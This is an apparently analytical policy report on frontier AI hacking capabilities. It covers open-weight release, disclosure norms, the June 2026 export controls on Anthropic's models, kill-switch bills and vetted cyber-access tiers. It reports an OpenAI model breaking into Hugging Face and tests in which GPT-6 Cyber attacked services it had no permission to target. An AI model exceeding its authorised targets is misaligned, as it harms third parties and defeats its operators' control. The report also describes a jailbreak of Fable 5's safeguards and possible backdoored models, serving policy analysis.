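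Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that he opposed a ban and considered open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He rejected the letter's assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years. Software makers can often issue a patch within days, so the example is stronger evidence against a general rule than it is about hacking. He also objected that open-weight models are very difficult to monitor or add safeguards to, and that nobody can withdraw them, which applies directly to hacking.

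Amodei therefore wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes degrees of openness that depend on a model's demonstrated safety. Saxe also says that evidence should decide, and he would support locking down a model if the evidence supported it. But he would release models until there is evidence of serious harm, and he gives more weight to how attackers and defenders use models in practice than to laboratory scores. Testing before release is safer for open-weight models because a developer cannot undo their release, as it can with a hosted model.

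The Hugging Face incident shows that an investigator may urgently need a capable model that will not refuse, and may have good reasons to run it privately, but it does not settle this disagreement. If the company had joined an approved-access programme before the attack, it could have had fewer refusals, but it would still have had to send the data elsewhere. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Its staff managed with a model that was already public, so the incident supports keeping such models available more than it supports publishing the weights of the strongest one.

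### Dependence on Chinese models

Saxe supports American open-weight models mainly to avoid dependence on Chinese ones. He asks readers to imagine that 80 per cent of AI use in liberal democracies runs on models under China's indirect control, and that these models execute commands on everyone's servers. He compares this to China controlling Windows. He admits that stronger American open-weight models would help some attackers, whose use no one could monitor, but he considers dependence on China a far greater risk. He also doubts that the United States and China could cooperate well enough to stop such capabilities from spreading.

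The 80 per cent figure is hypothetical, but the underlying concern is reasonable. When Hugging Face needed an open-weight model in a hurry, it chose a Chinese one. The comparison with Windows is less convincing, because Microsoft can change Windows through updates, while a Chinese developer cannot change or switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. The remaining danger is that someone trained the model to misbehave in particular circumstances, which users might not discover through testing.

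Even if that danger is serious, it does not mean that American companies should publish their strongest hacking models. To reduce dependence on Chinese models, they need open-weight models that businesses would prefer for ordinary work. Developers cannot neatly separate hacking ability from usefulness at ordinary work, because hacking ability grows out of general coding skill. But an American model roughly equal to the best Chinese open-weight model would give attackers little that they could not already download, while a much stronger one would give them new capabilities.

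A stronger American open-weight release would also weaken Saxe's case for hosted models. He wants defenders to have an "unfair advantage" from using the best models while attackers avoid them for fear of being watched. That advantage shrinks if attackers can download something nearly as good. Saxe told ChinaTalk that governments might spend hundreds of millions of dollars retraining open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi for attack, and a stronger American release would give those governments a better model to start from. His argument therefore supports American open weights up to about the level of their Chinese rivals. To justify releasing anything stronger, he would need to show that the added danger is smaller than the dependence the release would prevent. He asserts this but doesn't estimate either one.

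Other supporters of open models see Chinese ones as a resource. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, opposes protectionism against them and argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for researchers, who can study and modify open weights more freely than closed models.

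### How far full disclosure applies to AI models

Many supporters of wide release get their distrust of secrecy from the older dispute over publishing security flaws. Keeping a flaw secret helps only if attackers cannot find it themselves and the vendor fixes it even without publicity, and Schneier thought both assumptions were false. When Culp compared publishing flaws to shouting "Fire" in a crowded cinema, Schneier replied that "there actually is a fire" (quoted in Smith, *Full disclosure*). Schneier also wanted users to have the information, because people who do not know about a flaw cannot judge their own risk or choose a safer product.

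Opponents contested each assumption. A Microsoft blog post (2007) said that responsible vendors did fix privately reported flaws, and called it "hogwash" to assume that everybody else would soon notice what one researcher had found. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) argued that vendors responded to the threat of publication, so researchers did not always need to publish. Schneier largely agreed about the threat, provided it remained credible.

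AI has strengthened Schneier's side of the dispute over rediscovery. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, a software developer, who was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo. In an exchange in *Documentation* (Peisach, 2026), Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, suggested a rule that any security bug found by AI "is public."

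Linux 7.1 introduced guidance along these lines because several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered flaws at once, as Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* explains. The developers still ask people not to share exploit code publicly, and they keep a private list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and affect many users, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*. Since 26 October 2026, Stenberg and his colleagues on the curl project have asked for low- and medium-severity reports in public, while keeping high- and critical-severity ones private. Both groups of maintainers have given up secrecy where they think it no longer protects anyone, but kept it for the flaws that could do the most damage.

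Part of Schneier's argument about incentives also applies to models. If anyone can scan a product for flaws, its vendor has a strong reason to scan it first. Stenberg warns that projects that do not use AI tools give attackers time to find flaws the maintainers have missed. But while publishing a flaw puts pressure on one vendor, who can usually fix it, publishing a model exposes the mistakes of thousands of vendors at once. Some of these vendors have stopped issuing updates, as the scanner's manufacturer has, and others have closed and cannot be pressed to issue a patch.

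The argument about users transfers better. With a capable model, the hospital's technicians might discover that their scanner was vulnerable and disconnect it from the network, even though they could not repair it. They would not necessarily need the weights, since a hosted model or a scanning service could identify the same vulnerability. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Anthropic's free service sent the curl project 45 reports in November. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed most of the rest as ordinary bugs. A hospital with a closed commercial device would need a different service.

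The comparison fails when it comes to repair. A published flaw stops being a danger to users once they install the patch. A strong hacking model is dangerous because of its skill, so there is no single mistake to correct. A developer can add safeguards to a hosted model for every customer at once, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using the old copy. Defenders would then have to repair all the software that the model could help someone attack.

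Shostack's point about threats suggests that a developer could keep some of the benefit of disclosure without publishing a model immediately. It could announce in advance when it will widen access, much as a researcher sets a deadline for publishing a flaw, so that vendors know how long they have to search their own code. Vendors already face some of this pressure because rival developers may release similar models, but a developer cannot delay its rivals' releases if repairs are late.

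## The case for government control of release

A government can make all the companies under its jurisdiction delay a release, while a developer can only hold back its own model. Without a rule that binds both, a cautious developer may lose customers to a less careful rival. Supporters of government control also argue that a private company should not decide alone, because other people bear most of the risk. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals, patients suffer, while the developer goes on earning money from its other customers.

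Officials may also know things about a customer that the developer does not. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the US administration suspected one recipient of Mythos, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Other outlets named the South Korean firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, as is often the case when decisions depend on secret intelligence.

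Some developers want the government to have such powers. On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, and for the government to be able to block any model that the tests found unacceptably risky, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Schiff argues from experience with social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

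Governments can control release in several ways. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it releases a model or supplies it to certain customers. A testing requirement makes the company let others examine the model before release, but it has little effect unless somebody can act on a bad result. Export control limits which foreigners may receive a technology. Recall powers let officials order a company to withdraw a model that people already use. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to restrict an open-weight model has to act before its release.

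On 2 June the US administration chose a weaker option than any of these. An executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber agency CISA to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, according to Compliance Week, developers could give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. Ten days later, the administration used export control instead.

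### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5, the version with added safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

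Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but stressed that he was worried about frontier models from every laboratory.

The next day, a Friday, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and gave it 90 minutes, by Herrera and Nolan's account. At 5.21 pm Washington time, a letter arrived from the Commerce Department requiring Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its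 users' nationality. By 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone, though its older models remained available.

Talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, but exempted nobody from those on Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still negotiating their access with the government.

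Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the release and wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

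The order also affected Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this preview as government-mandated, although the June framework was supposed to be voluntary.

### How dangerous the bypass was

The administration's account came mainly from David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the bypass connected the consumer model to the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes a senior official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them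 for hours to work with us." Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

Anthropic did not claim its safeguards were perfect. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. The company thought every model on the market could be jailbroken in some narrow way, so applying the same standard would halt all new releases. When it later tested the technique on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration.

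Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, read the research at Anthropic's request and reached a similar conclusion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the researchers' results as ordinary defensive work, in which the model fixed flaws and helped write tests for the fixes. She argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier did block the technique, but the extra refusals suggest that it also made the model less useful to defenders, as she argued.

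Nearly 80 security executives and experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they considered Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so.

The public evidence on Fable 5 favours Anthropic, although the company ran the comparison itself and chose the outside expert. The government published no tests of its own. Anthropic's case is weaker for Mythos 5, which the order also covered. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, which is hard to reconcile with the open letter. The NSA had reportedly pushed for emergency controls even before Fable's launch. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source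 report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If that fear was part of the reason for the order, showing that Amazon's bypass was harmless would not have settled the matter.

### Whether the law allowed the order

Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power it used. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a frontier model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. Export law most clearly covers a model's weights, but customers of a hosted model never receive them, and US officials have not traditionally treated foreigners' use of American online software as an export.

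Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported abilities gave that fear a factual basis, but found no precedent for using this ground to restrict every foreigner. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

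Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground," partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

Even people who wanted more oversight objected to how the government had acted. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some export restrictions on frontier models might be warranted, but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" available. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since early 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The administration reportedly planned no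 similar controls on other companies' models of comparable ability. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the Pentagon's earlier decision to stop working with Anthropic.

Without published criteria, officials had no easy way to show that they had not acted out of spite, though none of this proves that they did. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working bypass would help attackers, and a real emergency may not allow weeks of hearings. But the government could have published in advance its standard for acting and still kept the technique secret. CEPA asks who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and by what process, and in June the public had no clear answers.

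### Proposed powers to block a release

Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to give the government explicit powers. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which came out of a draft called the Great American AI Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it.

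The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

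Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares Trahan's revised bill with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What officials could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July and since revised; not law |
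| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model released without prior approval | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A dangerous model, and growth in capabilities beyond a set pace | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A powerful model already in use, in certain emergencies | Introduced in July; not law |

Under the MONITOR Act, officials would have had to approve Fable 5 before its launch, so any dispute over its safeguards could have been settled before customers relied on it. Prior approval would not have ruled out a later order, because Amazon's researchers found their bypass after the release, even though government testers had already examined the safeguards. A regulator would still need the power to recall a model and a way to judge how serious a new jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for this, based on how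 much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easily people can find it and use it in an attack.

The regulator would also need enough skilled staff to test each model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed testing requirement that would depend on CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The requirement would have little force if CAISI could not keep up with new models. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises the opposite concern, that large companies might capture a strong regulator and leave only a few approved models on the market.

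A US licensing law cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading either, and they see more promise in better domestic rules that leave room for competition. Requiring domestic approval before release could still delay the strongest American models, which would give defenders time as long as those models stay ahead of foreign ones.

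### Allies that lose access

The June order cut off defenders in friendly countries as well as possible attackers. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Days earlier, a US presidential memorandum had required that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security points out that the administration then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, although the memorandum forbids vendors to do this to the United States.

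Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, call losing access to foreign AI models a demonstrated risk. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, so most countries must use models that another government can withdraw. A country that loses access may have to defend itself without the best tools, while attackers can still use open-weight models that are almost as good.

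Most countries cannot solve this by building a frontier model. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments use at least two independent suppliers, keep an open-weight model on their own computers, and regularly test whether they can switch to it. They also want allies to negotiate published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, and exemptions for their defenders.

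Frontier AI has been compared with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Allies who doubt American promises about AI may likewise pay for alternatives, or adopt Chinese models, as the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns. China could also restrict its developers' future models, so allies that switched to them would still depend on a foreign government.

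The immediate harm in June was probably modest. Anthropic's older models stayed online, and Woodward and Rogoyski identify no break-in caused by the outage. They accept that most successful attacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which defenders can correct without a frontier model. They worry mainly about the future, when a wider gap between attackers' and defenders' models could make a sudden loss of access much more serious.

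### Governments that keep flaws

Governments also have an interest in attack, because their intelligence services use unpatched flaws to break into foreign systems. Each flaw they keep secret for this purpose leaves their own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. An official who decides which defenders get a powerful model may work alongside an agency that would prefer some flaws to stay unpatched.

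US agencies weigh these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public and the vendor submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board then considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how valuable it is for intelligence or police work. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the military as well as civilian departments such as the Treasury and Commerce.

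The charter favours telling the vendor, and if the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year. But the process is executive policy, and agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can exempt a flaw from it. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that it had reviewed in earlier years and presumably kept secret until then. It did not publish how many it still held, so outsiders cannot work out what share it discloses.

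Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm if the exploit leaks. The NSA reportedly used one in Windows for more than five years before it lost control of the exploit. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to disrupt hospitals in England that had not installed the patch.

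Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that learn of a security flaw in their products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually long before a patch exists. The rules also bar people from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the vendor, and from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix unless officials are involved. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state groups. An increase in detected attacks is weak evidence that the rules caused it, but they clearly give the state early knowledge of unpatched flaws.

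The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026, while most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027. It is much narrower than China's, because manufacturers must report a flaw only when they learn that somebody is actively exploiting it. They must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under the Act, the phone maker in the earlier example would have to report an attack on the image library in its phones, but the maker of the hospital scanner would not, because separate EU rules cover medical devices.

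More than 50 security experts warned in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, that such reports would create a store of unpatched flaws that governments could misuse or hackers could steal. The final text lets the national team delay sharing a report on security grounds. Fewer people then know about the flaw, but the government that first received the report still does.

AI could greatly increase the number of software flaws that governments learn about early. Moussouris describes a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026 to coordinate scanning, check findings and set priorities for repairs. Anthropic has promised to take part and to give officials its most capable models before release. Government testers could then find flaws before the software's maintainers have had a chance to look for them. A law on prior approval could require testers to report those flaws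 to the maintainers, instead of letting a board that includes intelligence agencies decide whether to do so.

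## Can access be given to defenders and withheld from attackers?

Any company or government that restricts a model has to tell defenders from attackers, but the two often ask for the same thing. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks GPT-5.5 for a program that exploits a published flaw, to check that a repair works. The ordinary service flags the request as a possible security risk and shows a link for people who want authorised access. Anthropic and OpenAI now run large programmes to vet such people. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that Google also has a programme, Fairwind, which offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cyber guardrails.

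### From application to removal

A small firm that tests other companies' networks with their permission may find that AI models keep refusing to help. An owner or administrator of the firm's account can apply on behalf of everyone who works there. *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants, lists what they must provide, including the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and proof of their own identity. People who apply as individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie.

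The firm then has to show that it does security work. For Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, it only has to describe the work and declare that it protects its accounts properly. Red Team Access, which allows simulated attacks, requires outside evidence. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE that credits it with finding a flaw. A firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference.

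Proof of authorisation is the weakest step. A firm's old contract with one client doesn't show that the owner of the next target has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks companies that test their own systems to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It requires a separate approval for work on clients' systems, and the clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI likewise relies on signed declarations and makes users responsible for staying within their permission. Both companies mainly check who the applicant is, then trust the applicant to attack only systems whose owners have agreed.

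Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a higher one. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a case from before the current tiers existed, in which Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon.

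After approval, an administrator chooses which staff get access. OpenAI's reduced refusals are off by default. Anthropic's safeguards vary by tier, but every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data. Safeguards on other dangerous subjects, such as biology, remain in place.

In exchange, members accept closer monitoring. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this trade as central to the programme. Anthropic keeps records of members' use to look for abuse, though it exempts some organisations. Its software flags suspicious activity, and people review the flags. Organisations that use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service mostly cannot join yet because Bedrock does not support that human review. Keeping these records may deter defenders who handle confidential material, such as the investigators at Hugging Face who kept their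 attack records on their own computers.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its rules. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days.

### The tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic introduced its three tiers on 6 October 2026. In August, OpenAI had divided its Daybreak programme, the successor to the first version of Trusted Access for Cyber, into Blue and Red tiers.

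| Access | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
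| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and research into flaws |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | Finding flaws and developing exploits |

Anthropic includes its strongest models in every access tier and mainly varies the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the generally available versions block most cyber work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

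OpenAI varies both the safeguards and the models. Red organisations can use models OpenAI trained specifically for security research. Blue members meet fewer refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but according to OpenAI's help page they get the standard safeguards on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, is the most restricted of OpenAI's security models. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra that, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, was trained to find and validate flaws while keeping to the targets researchers set. Shao reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Such an exploit could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it.

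OpenAI first offered the model to a few approved Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. By default, customers can connect their own software to it only from networks OpenAI has approved.

Vetting the customer doesn't prevent the model itself from attacking the wrong target, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test based on that incident. OpenAI surrounded the model with easily compromised services that it had no permission to attack, and gave it a hard task. GPT-6 Cyber attacked such a service in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added its usual safety instructions, the rate fell to zero.

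The further approval required for GPT-6 Cyber probably protects less than its position at the top of the table suggests. *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives results from ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals scored 42.4 per cent. Irregular, an AI security laboratory, also found the two models broadly comparable, although GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Organisations in Daybreak Red can already use Astra with fewer refusals, so an attacker who got into Daybreak Red would have most of GPT-6 Cyber's ability without needing the further approval.

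### The October test of Anthropic's tiers

When Anthropic launched its tiers, it published a test of whether they changed what a user could do. The test used CyScenarioBench, a set of offensive operations that each take several stages. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks:

| Version of Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
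|---|---|---|
| General sale, without membership | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | Not reported |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

The safeguards clearly change with the tier. They would make it hard for a member with Defense Access to use the model for a complete attack, but they would not hinder a professional attack tester. Defense Access let through 4 of 50 tasks, though with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 19 per cent.

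OpenAI found a similar divide when it tested its models on advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters, but OpenAI has also trained the general model itself to refuse such requests.

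Anthropic concluded that it could make advanced capabilities "safely available to a broader set of defenders." In its test, the model performed exactly as well under Red Team Access as it did without safeguards, so an attacker who obtained that access would have the model's full ability on tasks like these. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, mentions that the tier still blocks deploying ransomware and damaging physical systems, but the remaining blocks stopped none of the 50 tasks. The tier's safety therefore depends mostly on whom Anthropic admits. The test did not examine this, so Anthropic's conclusion also needs evidence about admissions.

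Anthropic could test its admissions by hiring people to apply under false pretences and counting how many it admits. It could also ask genuine but little-known security workers to apply and count how many it wrongly rejects. To measure how often its filters interrupt honest work, it could give Defense Access members a set of legitimate tasks. CyScenarioBench doesn't measure this because it contains offensive operations, which the filters should block. Anthropic warns in its guide that members may still meet refusals for work their tier allows.

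### Refusing a defender and admitting an attacker

Vetting can wrongly refuse a defender or admit an attacker. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for an access tier, and 100 of them are attackers. A quick check accepts 95 per cent of the defenders and stops 90 per cent of the attackers, so it refuses 495 defenders and admits 10 attackers. A stricter check stops 98 per cent of the attackers but accepts only 80 per cent of the defenders, because many lack the right documents. It admits 2 attackers and refuses 1,980 defenders, which means it keeps out 8 more attackers than the quick check but turns away 1,485 more defenders.

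The stricter check is justified if eight attackers could do more damage with the model than those defenders could prevent. Whether they could depends on the tier of access. An attacker with Defense Access would still face most of the blocks in Anthropic's test, so a quick check may be enough. The same attacker with Red Team Access would face almost none, which is a good reason to require longer reviews and more evidence for that tier.

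Better evidence can reduce both errors. Anthropic prefers links to public registries, which it can check independently, over screenshots and LinkedIn profiles. A genuine tester can supply a registry link in minutes, while an impostor would find one hard to fake. But a certificate that proves skill doesn't prove good intentions. A criminal can pass an exam, and a hostile government can set up a firm that does real testing work for real clients.

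Delaying a defender's access can do as much harm as refusing it. Hugging Face's investigators needed help within hours in July, so a two-day review would have been too slow. Defenders therefore have to get approved for access before they are attacked, and many small organisations will not think to apply in time.

Wrongly refusing a defender is also easier to notice than wrongly admitting an attacker, because refused defenders complain and admitted attackers have every reason to keep quiet. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response to such complaints. That model's predecessor had completed only 57.3 per cent of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Neither company's guide gives figures for attackers wrongly admitted or defenders wrongly refused. Without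 these figures, the companies may relax their rules in response to complaints while underestimating the danger from attackers they have admitted.

Attackers can also get access without applying, by buying it from an approved member or taking over a member's account. Both companies forbid members to pass on their access. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September, and Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to control their staff's devices and carry out background checks. These measures make theft harder, but do little against a member who sells access or a trusted employee who misuses it. The companies have to catch those cases through monitoring, but an unauthorised test of a network may look much like an authorised one.

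Jailbreaks are a separate risk, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5 in June. They matter most for the public models and the defensive tiers, where safeguards still block a lot. An attacker with Red Team Access would seldom need a jailbreak.

### Who is left out

Most small organisations can now apply for some form of access. Todd writes that Defense Access is open to critical infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. They need no certificates or public record of research, but they must secure their accounts to Anthropic's standard, which becomes stricter on 15 December 2026. A hospital with one IT employee may struggle to do that, let alone use the model well.

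New testing firms face more serious obstacles. Red Team Access requires background checks, company-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. One recent CVE credit is enough to meet the evidence requirement, but a new firm with no CVE credit or accreditation must wait until it is a year old, however skilled its staff.

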